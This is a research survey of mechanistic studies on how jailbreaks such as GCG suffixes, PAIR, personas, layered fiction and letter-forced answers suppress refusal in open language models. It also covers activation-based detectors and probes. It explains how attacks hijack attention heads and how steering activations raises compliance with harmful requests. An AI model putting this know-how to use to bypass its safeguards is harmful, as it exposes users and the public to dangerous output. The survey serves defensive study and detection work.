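Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three attacks: a persona, PAIR's automated rewriting, and requests written as programming tasks. In Llama, the persona left the harmfulness signal in place but suppressed refusal, in line with Zhao and colleagues' result for templates. PAIR pushed the harmfulness signal below its level for harmless prompts. The programming format lowered both signals and produced activations close to those for harmless requests.

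But these measurements don't fully explain why the attacks succeeded. In Llama, the successful PAIR prompts still activated the refusal direction, yet the model answered. In Qwen, the persona and PAIR attacks left both signals at moderate to high levels. If a strong refusal signal at the end of the prompt were enough to cause a refusal, these attacks should have failed. The directions may miss part of what controls the reply, or the signal may have been too weak.

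Chua and colleagues' claims about how widely the separation holds should also be read with some caution. They compared the directions in five model families but tested the attacks in only two. Their account of Qwen is inconsistent. In one passage they report a low similarity of 0.05 to 0.17 between the prompt's harmfulness and refusal directions across most layers, but in another they list Qwen among the families where the two are most entangled.

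They also looked for a harmfulness direction in the model's replies, by averaging activations over the first 32 tokens and comparing harmful replies with harmless ones. The signal was strong during answers to the persona and PAIR prompts, including in Llama, where PAIR had suppressed it in the prompt. It was weaker for the programming format, but still above the level for harmless replies. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the harmfulness signal in the request without suppressing it in the answer.

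By the time this later signal appears, the answer has put harmful text into the context and given the model new evidence, so the signal doesn't show that the model had recognised the request as harmful all along. The plotted values also come from the token where each type of attack scored highest, which makes the recovery look stronger than it would if the values were averaged over the reply.

If jailbreaks exploit a gap between recognising harm and refusing, closing that gap should stop attacks under which the model still partly recognises the harm. Chua and colleagues tried to close it by training the models to activate both directions together on harmful requests, in the prompt and in the reply. The table compares the results for Llama with those of ordinary refusal training on the same data. The last column gives refusals on XSTest's harmless questions.

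| Llama-3.1 8B | PAIR success | Programming-format success | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 4.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Training on both directions | 6.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |

As expected, linking the directions helped least against the programming format, where the model barely recognised the harm. But this pattern doesn't show that the link was responsible, because ordinary refusal training was just as effective against PAIR and also failed on the programming format, and the new method included some of that training too. The new method's clearest advantage was that the model refused fewer harmless questions, as one would expect if its refusals depended more closely on whether it recognised harm.

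### Using the harm score as a detector

If a model still represents a request as harmful when it fails to refuse, a detector could use that representation to block the request. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, from the harm score. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages, and it flags a request if the score is positive. The model already computes the necessary activations before it writes anything, so the detector adds little computation.

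They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that each detector flagged.

| Model under attack | Detector | Suffixes | Persuasion | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama-2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 76.0% |
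| Llama-3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% |

Latent Guard caught far more persuasion prompts than Llama Guard 3, which missed nearly all of them. Although persuasion is the attack that most often lowers the harm score, even the weakened signal inside the attacked model was more useful here than the separate classifier's output. For templates in Qwen2, however, Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4% and Latent Guard caught 53.5%.

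Latent Guard relies only on the harm score, so its results also show how often the score stayed positive under each attack. Between a quarter and nearly three fifths of the successful persuasion prompts had negative (harmless) scores. Template prompts always had positive scores in the two Llama models, but almost half had negative scores in Qwen2. The finding that models still recognise harm in template prompts therefore holds only for the two Llama models.

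Even a positive score could be a response to the jailbreak text rather than to the harmful request inside it. A template with a hostile or vulgar persona might look harmful whatever the user asks for. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would show whether this happens, but the comparison doesn't include any. It does include harmless questions that each model had wrongly refused. Latent Guard correctly passed 100% of these for Llama-2, 78.5% for Llama-3 and 91.6% for Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 passed 84.4%, 50% and 50%.

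Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack on the models' weights, in which they trained the models further on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer other harmful requests, but their harm scores for those requests hardly changed, so in this case the training weakened refusal without removing the signal of harm.

Latent Guard did much worse on text unlike its examples. On OpenAI's moderation data set, where most of the text isn't a clear instruction, the Qwen2 version caught only 21.5% of sexual content and 39.5% of hate speech. Adding a small number of examples from the same data set (50 for sexual content) raised these rates to 94.1% and 91.9%. These figures cover only harmful text, so they don't show whether the added examples also caused more false alarms.

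The Llama-2 version initially did better, with detection rates of about 80% or more in every category of that data set. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, it caught 72.7% of unsafe messages but passed only 35.3% of safe ones. Some of its high detection rates may therefore come from a tendency to label unfamiliar text as harmful.

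## How a prompt keeps refusal from forming

If a model can detect a harmful request and still answer it, the failure must occur between detection and the start of the reply. The model predicts the first word of its reply at the last template token, and information about the request can reach that token only through attention heads. A jailbreak could stop the heads from attending to the request, change the information they pass on, or strengthen a competing signal without changing the refusal signal.

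### Attention drawn to a suffix

Arditi and colleagues tested one optimised suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They gave the model 128 harmful instructions that it normally refused, each with no suffix, with the optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the model's activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the instruction had no suffix or a random one. With the optimised suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests.

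The researchers then measured how much each head's output added along the refusal direction and picked the eight that added the most. These heads normally attend mainly to the instruction. With the optimised suffix in the prompt, they attended to the suffix instead and added much less along the refusal direction.

A head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight the suffix gains comes from other tokens. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on the instruction, whose content scores 10 along the refusal direction, and the rest on text that scores zero. The head then writes 8 along that direction. If a suffix that also scores zero takes most of the weight and leaves the instruction with 20%, the head writes only 2, although the instruction hasn't changed.

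Arditi and colleagues warn that they studied a single suffix on a single model. They also only observed the attention heads, and didn't force attention back to the instruction to see whether the model would refuse again.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied far more suffixes and did intervene. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized against a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

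Researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all of the attacks then failed. This is not very surprising, because the block has almost the same effect on the first word of the reply as deleting the suffix. The instruction comes before the suffix, so its tokens can't hold any information about it, and the suffix can affect that first word only through the template tokens.

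The tests that fixed the start of the reply are more informative, because later tokens can attend to the suffix directly. When the researchers made the reply open with filler or a single word of agreement, the block still stopped almost every attack. When they supplied a whole agreeable opening, it stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. These suffixes evidently do more than make an agreeable opening likely, which is how Qi and colleagues explain suffix attacks.

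Ben-Tov and colleagues also paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request. They copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. But that output includes information from both the instruction and the suffix, so the test doesn't show whether the suffix's influence matters more than the loss of the instruction's influence.

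To measure both influences, they calculated how much of the attention output at the last template token came from each part of the prompt. If $y$ is the whole output and $c_T$ is the part that comes from a set of tokens $T$, the dominance of those tokens is

$$D_T = \frac{\langle c_T, y\rangle}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

The scores for all the tokens add up to 1. If the output is (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 2), its dominance score is 12/16, or 0.75. Unlike attention weights, this score also reflects what the heads copy from each token.

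On 30 harmful instructions, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, such as random characters, unrelated facts and style instructions, while the harmful instruction had much less influence than usual. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. This pattern held even among attempts that ended in refusal, so dominance is not high only because the model is about to comply. Suppressing the suffixes' dominance at least halved the attacks' success, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

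The researchers ran the knockout and copying tests only on Gemma, but they also checked the link with dominance on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.1 8B. The evidence that optimised suffixes take over the template tokens is therefore fairly strong. It doesn't extend to readable jailbreaks, because a handwritten jailbreak that demands cooperation was among the comparison texts, which had much lower dominance than the optimised suffixes.

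### Heads that lose the signal and heads that keep it

Readable attacks might suppress particular attention heads in some other way. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compared heads in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B under attacks that included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-example prompts. The comparison needed pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version, and about 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 378 such pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

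Researchers started with the refusal direction in a middle layer and worked backwards through the attention weights to find which outputs from each earlier attention head would add to it. This gave each head a score on each prompt. They kept the heads whose scores separated harmful from harmless requests, then checked how the jailbreaks changed those scores.

| Effect of a successful jailbreak on the head's score | Llama-3 8B, of 416 heads | Llama-2 7B, of 480 heads |
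|---|---|---|
| Little change | 80 | 43 |
| Lower | 21 | 20 |
| Higher | 17 | 19 |

Heads with lower scores were mostly in the first four layers, and those with higher scores were mostly in layers 5 to 12. To test whether weakening the early heads could cause a jailbreak, the researchers pushed their outputs away from refusal on plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised the success rate from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Changing about 20 random heads in the same way gave success rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%.

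Changing a few early heads can therefore stop refusal, although Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may use other routes. The random heads are a fair comparison only if they were at similar depths to these early heads, since a change in an early layer passes through more of the network.

Yin and colleagues interpret the heads with higher scores as evidence that jailbreaks bypass the model's recognition of harm without erasing it, but their breakdown by token makes this less certain. The words of the harmful request contributed almost nothing to the scores of either kind of head. The difference came from the jailbreak text, which lowered the scores of the early heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of the others by about as much. As with Latent Guard's harm score, the surviving signal may be a reaction to the jailbreak's wording rather than a lasting trace of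 the request.

These heads also account for only part of the activity that remains under attack. In Llama-2, average activity in the middle layers fell from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack, and suppressing the heads lowered it only to 0.181. The measure ignores sign, so a push against refusal counts as much as a push towards it.

The signal can be used to detect attacks, whatever it represents. Yin and colleagues built a detector that needs no training and adds up scores from many parts of the model that respond to harm. On one set of attacks against a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the detector scored 0.976 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Gemma's own refusals scored 0.270.

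### A pull towards continuing

A prompt can also prevent refusal by strengthening whatever competes with it. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* compared two prompts that had the same words but differed in where they placed a phrase inviting the model to continue. The model usually refused when the phrase was inside the user's turn, but more often continued into a harmful answer when the phrase came after the turn had ended. Like prefilling, this isn't a jailbreak in the narrow sense.

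To find the heads responsible in Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers copied the output of one head at a time between the two runs and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Their formula for ranking heads is puzzling because, as written, it would give the highest score to a head with no effect. To test what the heads do, they separately deleted each of the ten top-ranked heads in turn. They called a head a safety head if deleting it made attacks succeed more often, and a continuation head if attacks succeeded less often.

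Next they amplified the heads. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Llama-2 with three public sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | No change | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The opposite effects partly follow from the method, since the researchers had sorted the heads by their effect on these same three sets. A defence they developed offers a better check. It favours tokens that become more likely when the safety heads are strengthened, and disfavours tokens that become more likely when the continuation heads are strengthened. On JailbreakBench, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 26% to 11% in Llama-2 and from 36% to 9% in Qwen2.5. With random heads, the same procedure cut the rates only to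 24% and 30%, so the choice of heads matters.

It is less clear that the continuation heads are responsible for continuation in general. The tests measured only the success of one kind of attack. They did not measure how these heads affect ordinary text, and the researchers left suffix, role-play and multi-turn attacks to future work.

The safety heads also seem to have different functions in the two models. On the reply-inversion test, in which the model has to say whether a request is harmful, removing Llama-2's safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. Removing Qwen2.5's made no difference, but amplifying them reduced the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. We would expect these results if Llama-2's safety heads help it recognise harm and Qwen2.5's make refusal words such as "No" more likely, since "No" is the wrong answer to a harmful request on this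 test. The same attack may therefore compete with recognition in one model and with refusal in another.

### Forcing a one-letter answer

An answer format that nobody designed as an attack can also suppress refusal. WMDP is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) rewrote its questions as open-ended ones and gave both versions to Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions (Qwen3 far fewer than Llama) but almost none of the multiple-choice ones.

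Llama also chose the correct letter about as often for questions it usually refused in open-ended form as for questions it never refused. A multiple-choice score on hazardous topics therefore measures what a model knows, but is weak evidence of whether it would refuse to explain it.

To see where the model's processing of the two formats diverges, the researchers estimated its next token at each layer. For open questions that Llama tended to refuse, the first token of a refusal became gradually more likely from about layer 11. In the multiple-choice version, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while that of the refusal token stayed near zero.

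The refusal direction showed a similar contrast. At layer 11, Llama's activations on the open questions it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with this direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. In Qwen3, the difference was weak and noisy.

Epifantsev and colleagues then ablated the ten heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that the model usually refused in open form, this lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of the refusal token from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect.

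Some of this rise is automatic, because the probability the letter loses goes to other tokens. But if that probability had spread over them proportionally, the refusal token would have reached only about 0.012. The letter heads seem to suppress refusal, but only slightly, and the letter is still by far the likelier answer. The effect was even smaller in Qwen3.

In Llama, the refusal signal is already weak at layer 11, several layers before the letter emerges, so competition from the emerging letter can't have weakened it there. The instruction to answer with a letter probably keeps much of the signal from forming in the first place. Epifantsev and colleagues did find that this instruction was the decisive part of the prompt, whether it was in the system prompt or the user's turn.

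### Two signals under seven attacks

Each of these studies used its own method, so differences between their results could come from the method as well as the attack. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied a single method to seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of the same study, so the two aren't independent evidence.

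The researchers measured how much the output of each attention head and MLP layer favoured a refusal word such as "Sorry" over an agreeable word such as "Sure". In Llama-2 7B, one head (the refusal head) contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and another (the agreement head) to agreeing to safe ones. In the table, 1 is the refusal head's normal level on harmful requests and the agreement head's normal level on safe ones.

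| Prompt | Llama-2 7B, agreement head | Llama-2 7B, refusal head | Vicuna 7B, agreement head | Vicuna 7B, refusal head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| GCG suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| AutoDAN (evolved readable prompt) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GPTFuzz (varied human-written templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
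| ReNeLLM (request inside another task) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (layered fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| CodeChameleon (request as code) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In He and colleagues' measurements, the signal that an attack changes depends on the model as well as the attack, although they conclude that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement. In Llama-2, layered fiction did both, while GPTFuzz mostly weakened refusal and GCG left the refusal head at full strength. In Vicuna, four of the seven attacks left the refusal head at 0.99 or above.

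The result for GCG seems to conflict with what Arditi and colleagues found, since their suffix suppressed the heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction. The two studies used different models and chose heads in different ways, so both results may be right. In one GCG example from Llama-2, words of apology and words of agreement were both among the most likely candidates until the last few layers, where agreement became more likely. A suffix may be able to succeed by outweighing refusal as well as by preventing it.

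The method also affects where researchers find the important heads. In Llama-2 7B, He and colleagues found them from about layer 20 onward, while Yin and colleagues found that attacks weakened heads in the first few layers. He and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the output word, which is easy to see only near the end of the network. An early head can matter just as much by changing what later heads receive, but this measure would miss it.

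They also report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between the activity of the two kinds of head and how safe a probe rated a jailbreak prompt. Some correlation was likely from the start, because they used the probe's direction to choose the words for scoring the heads. And since they recorded the heads' activity without changing it, the correlations don't show that the heads caused the jailbreaks to succeed.

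### Refusals that fade or arrive late

In Llama-2, the refusal head stayed at full strength under PAIR even though the attack could succeed. One reason is that He and colleagues took these measurements before the reply began, and in some successful jailbreaks the model first apologises and says it can't help, then gives the harmful answer. In one PAIR example, refusal words remained the most likely candidates from the middle layers to the last, just as they do for a plain harmful request.

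In an AutoDAN reply that the researchers followed token by token, the refusal head was strongly active during the apology. Its activity then dropped, the activations stopped pointing towards refusal, and the model began to answer. In a successful attack with layered fiction, by contrast, the refusal head never became strongly active, and the whole reply resembled an answer to a safe request.

A measurement at the end of the prompt would classify the AutoDAN reply as an ordinary refusal, and so would a grader that searches for stock apologies. Shallow safety training doesn't fully explain such replies, because a model whose safety depends mainly on its first few words should be safe once it has begun to refuse. The refusal may fade because the jailbreak's instructions are still in the context after the apology, so later tokens can still attend to them. He and colleagues tracked individual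 examples and did not test what causes the fading.

A model can also agree to help and then decline, as in a separate group of Ben-Tov and colleagues' failed GCG attacks. Short samples can miss changes in either direction. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* limited replies to 32 tokens, about enough for an apology or an agreeable opening, so its success rates may not reflect how the full answers would have ended.

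### Refusal during a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a refusal much more text in which to form or fade. To find out when this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues took prompts whose outcome depended on the chain of thought. They cut each chain after every sentence, had the model finish from that point ten times, and checked how much the outcomes still varied.

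With this method, they found that the first sentence often determines the outcome in the distilled Llama model, but not in gpt-oss-20b. Training may explain the difference. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to recall its safety rules and reason about them before answering, while DeepSeek documents no specific safety training for its distilled models. But the two models also differ in size and architecture, and the comparison covers only 32 of these prompts for each model.

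The distilled model's sensitivity to the wording of its first sentence may come from the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. For one harmful request, the researchers took five opening sentences from the Llama model's own reasoning and gave them to a Qwen model distilled from the same larger model. The two openings that most reliably led Llama to comply also reliably led Qwen to comply, and the two that most reliably led Llama to refuse mostly led Qwen to refuse. The fifth gave mixed results in Qwen.

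Many prompts had the same outcome whichever chain of thought the model wrote, especially in gpt-oss. The outcome may have been fixed before the model began to reason, or it may have been determined during the chain of thought and come out the same every time. Repeated sampling can't distinguish the two cases.

Reasoning written under steering can make a model comply even after the steering stops, so Yang and colleagues warn that attacks could target the chain of thought. A prompt that can influence how the reasoning starts might not need to suppress refusal before the reply begins. But neither study tested this with an ordinary jailbreak; both placed the altered reasoning directly in the model's output.

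## Whether jailbreak success can be predicted for unseen attacks

Researchers found most of the mechanisms described so far by studying attacks they had already collected. A correct account of why jailbreaks work should also distinguish successful attempts from failed ones when the attack is new. In earlier studies, Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal, Ball and colleagues for the change that each type of jailbreak causes, and others for the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Any of these may differ from what determines whether a particular jailbreak succeeds. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict success from the prompt's activations, before the model had written anything.

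One study aimed to test the universality hypothesis, the idea that different jailbreaks rely on the same internal features. If it holds, a simple defence aimed at those features could stop attacks that nobody has written yet. If each attack instead relies on its own features, defenders have to deal with attacks one at a time.

### 10,800 attempts, mostly failures

Kirch and colleagues rewrote 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods, many of them from Wei and colleagues. Together with the 300 unmodified requests, this gave 10,800 attempts. The methods include personas, style rules, ciphers, sample dialogues and GCG suffixes. Not all 35 were meant to work, because one is the reversed version of refusal suppression, which Wei and colleagues had used as a control.

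Five open chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered the prompts, and HarmBench's classifier labelled each reply. A reply counted as a success if it fulfilled the request, even with warnings attached. The last column of the table shows how accurately probes predicted these labels for attack methods included in their training data. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Success rate of the median method | Success rate of the best method | Probe accuracy on known attacks |
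|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | At least 70% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | Over 80% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | Over 80% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | Over 60% | At least 70% |

Attacks rarely succeeded on most of the models. On Llama-3.2 3B, the best method worked on about 42 of the 300 requests, and the median method worked on about six.

A failed jailbreak in this data can be either a refusal or an answer too vague or garbled to use. Base64 attacks failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 mainly because the model couldn't read Base64, and some cipher attacks may have failed on these small models for the same reason. To predict success, a probe therefore has to predict both whether the model will refuse and whether it can do the task.

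The labels are also uncertain. Kirch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the success rates that HarmBench's classifier and StrongReject gave to groups of prompts. But Mu's comparison showed that graders can agree on rates while many individual labels are wrong, and a probe learns from individual labels. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, checked labels from both graders by hand and found that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm.

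Whether a prompt succeeds can also change from one reply to the next. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 replies to each request without changing its wording, and the success rate reached 50%, as judged by a language model. If a prompt works three times in ten, no probe can correctly predict the label of a single reply more than 70% of the time. Some of the probes' errors may therefore come from the labels rather than from missing features.

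### From known attacks to unseen ones

Kirch and colleagues tried a linear probe, a small neural network (an MLP with eight hidden units) and a small transformer. The probes read activations at the final token of the prompt, averaged over all layers in the main experiments. They balanced the data so that half of the attempts were successes, then trained the probes on 80% of the attempts and tested them on the rest. Every attack method appeared in both sets. The accuracies in the table come from this test. The nonlinear probes did only slightly better than the linear one.

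The test on unseen attacks used the ten most successful methods, leaving each one out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many individual results were worse than guessing. Only a few probes exceeded 80%. The nonlinear probes had the same problem as the linear ones.

Ministral was the exception, with consistently higher accuracy on unseen attacks. Kirch and colleagues note that it had no explicit safety training. Its probes also had far more successful jailbreaks to train on, since the median attack method succeeded on about 78 requests. Determining whether safety training or the amount of data explains the higher accuracy would require more successful jailbreaks of the other models.

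Kirch and colleagues infer from the poor transfer that different jailbreaks exploit distinct, nonlinear features of the prompt. Some of the 35 methods are closely related, such as a request for an encyclopedia article with a title and the same request without one, so leaving out a single method may leave a near-copy in the training data. This makes the test easier than leaving out a whole family of methods, so the failures are harder to dismiss.

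### Recognising the attack instead of its effect

A probe can predict success fairly well on known attacks just by identifying the attack method, because balancing the data as a whole doesn't balance it within each method. Suppose 4% of all attempts on Llama-3.2 3B succeeded, and the researchers balanced the data by dropping most of the failures. About 80% of the remaining attempts would be successes for the best method, which had a 14% success rate, and about 33% for a method with a 2% success rate. Someone who knew only the method could predict success for the first and failure for the second, and be right 80% and 67% of the time. These figures are fairly close to the probes' accuracy.

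A probe can also do well by learning which requests a model tends to answer, without learning anything about jailbreaks. This is possible because each request appears under all the methods, so the same request can be in both the training and the test data.

These shortcuts would also help explain the poor transfer. A probe that recognises attacks would make nearly the same prediction for every prompt from a new attack, based on which known attack the prompts resembled. Its accuracy would then depend on how many of the new attempts succeeded. If the prompts resembled those of an effective attack but 70% of the attempts failed, the probe would predict success for nearly all of them and be right about 30% of the time.

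*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows how easily probes pick up such signals. It tested two harm probes on a pair of text collections that were both harmless. It reports AUROC, the chance that a random prompt from one group scores higher than a random prompt from the other, so 0.5 means no separation. The probe from an early layer separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful from harmless requests with only 0.643. The probe from a middle layer detected harm better, at 0.933, but it also separated the harmless collections at 0.792.

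A fairer test of the universality hypothesis would compare the probes with a guess based only on the method and the request. It would also measure whether a probe can rank attempts within a single unseen attack, where knowing the method doesn't help.

### A shared cause that a probe can miss

A probe trained on one attack can fail to predict whether another will succeed, even if the same mechanism determines the outcome of both. In the earlier example, a model refuses whenever the two coordinates of an activation add up to more than 5, and a harmful request starts at (4, 3). Attack A lowers the first coordinate, by 3 when it succeeds and by 1 when it fails. Its successes lie at (1, 3) and its failures at (3, 3), so a probe trained on A learns to predict success when the first coordinate is below 2. Attack B lowers the second coordinate instead, so its successes lie at (4, 0) and its failures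 at (4, 2). The probe predicts that every attempt with B will fail, and it is right half the time.

Yet adding 3 to the first coordinate moves B's successes to (7, 0), and the model refuses again. In the same way, Ball and colleagues could stop one type of jailbreak with another type's vector even if a probe built on one type can't predict when the other will work. An experimenter can restore refusal just by pushing the activation far enough, but predicting success requires telling apart attempts that may differ only slightly.

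In this example, the probe can also do worse than guessing. If B's successes lay at (3, 1) and its failures at (1.5, 4), the probe trained on A would get all of them wrong. The model would still be following the same linear rule, but the probe misses it because the second coordinate never varied in the training data. A probe trained on many attacks sees more variation, but real activations have thousands of coordinates, and a new attack may change some that the training attacks did not.

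Lin and colleagues' measurements suggest that a predictor can also fail on an unseen attack because its threshold no longer fits, even if the feature it uses still tracks success. On Llama-2 7B, successful prompts lay closer to the harmless centre than failed ones under both GCG and PAIR, but even failed PAIR prompts were closer on average than successful GCG prompts. A threshold learned from GCG would therefore label the average failed PAIR prompt a success. Kirch and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on the threshold. A ranking measure such as AUROC, calculated separately for each unseen attack, would show whether the feature still distinguished successful prompts from failed ones.

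Averaging over layers can hide shared features too. If an attack raises a signal by 1 in an early layer and lowers it by 1 in a later one, the average doesn't change. Reading a single token can also miss features, since Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a probe on the final layer of Llama-3.1 8B caught 65% of HarmBench's requests at the last template token but only 43% at the end of the user's message. For a set of malicious emails, it caught 29% at the last template token and 71% at the end of the message.

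*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a probe missing available information. Its harm probes failed to flag most of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar data sets. When asked directly whether those requests were safe, the models being probed classified between 96.5% and 99.8% of them correctly. The question changes the prompt, so a model may work out the harm only when asked. Even so, a probe's failure doesn't show that the model lacks the property the probe was meant to read.

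Kirch and colleagues accept this limit. They use "universal" for features simple enough for current probes to detect, and they acknowledge that more complex shared features may exist. Their results are good evidence against a simple signal of success that one probe can detect under every attack, but much weaker evidence that each attack has its own mechanism.

### Steering with the probes

To test whether the features affected behaviour, Kirch and colleagues used the probes to shift activations in a middle layer towards predicted jailbreak success in one condition and towards predicted failure in the other. If a probe had only learned a by-product of success, neither shift should have changed compliance much.

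With the linear probe, they added or subtracted a fixed vector, as in ordinary steering. A nonlinear probe has no single direction that always means success, so they used gradients to find, for each activation, small changes that would move the probe's prediction towards a target. Suppose that jailbreaks succeed when the two coordinates of an activation have the same sign, and that two failed attempts lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Adding (2, 0) to both moves (−1, 1) to (1, 1), where it would succeed, but moves (1, −1) to (3, −1), where it would still fail. Choosing the change separately for each activation can move both to points where they would succeed.

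The researchers tested the interventions on 100 plain harmful requests that were not in the training data. They kept only settings that left scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, almost unchanged. Pushing towards success with the MLP probe nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. Pushing towards failure lowered the rate at least as much as a short round of safety training on the same data. The MLP probe had the largest overall effect of the three in both directions.

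Two probes can predict jailbreak success equally well but differ in how well they steer the model, because they may detect different properties, and changing a property alters the reply only if the model uses it. Kirch and colleagues interpret the MLP probe's stronger steering effect this way, as evidence that the features behind jailbreak success are nonlinear.

But the linear and nonlinear interventions differed in more than the shape of the boundary. The linear method pushed every activation by the same amount, while the nonlinear method adjusted the amount to the probe's prediction. The nonlinear method also had 24 candidate settings in each direction, compared with five for the linear method, which made it easier to find one that changed compliance without lowering MMLU scores. A linear probe with a push adjusted to its prediction would be a better comparison. The transformer probe is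 also a difficulty for the nonlinear account, because it is nonlinear too but steered less effectively than the MLP.

The test requests contained no jailbreaks, so the experiment showed only that the probes could change how readily a model answers harmful requests in general. It did not show that reversing the features a jailbreak had changed would stop that jailbreak. In one example, Gemma gave advice on hiding self-harm scars in response to a plain request, then refused after the defensive push.

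The study's probes did not recognise success under unseen attacks, but pushing activations in a way learned from jailbreaks worked on requests with no jailbreak text. We would expect both results if many jailbreaks act on a general tendency to comply, but each does so in a different way. To test this, researchers could train a probe without one family of attacks, use it to push activations towards refusal, and see whether attacks from that family stop working.

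### Detecting jailbreaks, whether or not they work

A defender may only need to detect a jailbreak attempt, not predict whether it will succeed. Several studies have tested whether detectors based on a model's activations can recognize unfamiliar attacks. In these studies, unlike in Kirch and colleagues' task, a failed jailbreak also counts as something to detect.

Kadali and Papalexakis could separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, starting in the model's early layers. But their training and test jailbreaks came from the same public collection, which consists mainly of personas, role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, with no optimised suffixes or automated rewriting. Their result is therefore little evidence about new kinds of attack. They blocked 78% of jailbreaks by skipping layers, but that figure includes cases where the model produced broken or repetitive text. Most of the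 22 jailbreaks that still worked were personas and role-play, which were common in the classifiers' training data, so familiar kinds of attack can also succeed.

Harm detectors can fail on new data even when the requests aren't disguised. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one set of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-back prompts from the same sets but collapsed on other sets. Fomin trained probes on a much wider mix of 18 data sets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text, and left out one set at a time. The table compares the two studies' results for Llama-3.1 8B.

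| Study | Harmful prompts used in training | HarmBench requests flagged | AdvBench requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | BeaverTailsEval only | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | ForbiddenQuestions only | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Fomin | All sets except the one tested | 42.8% | 90.8% |

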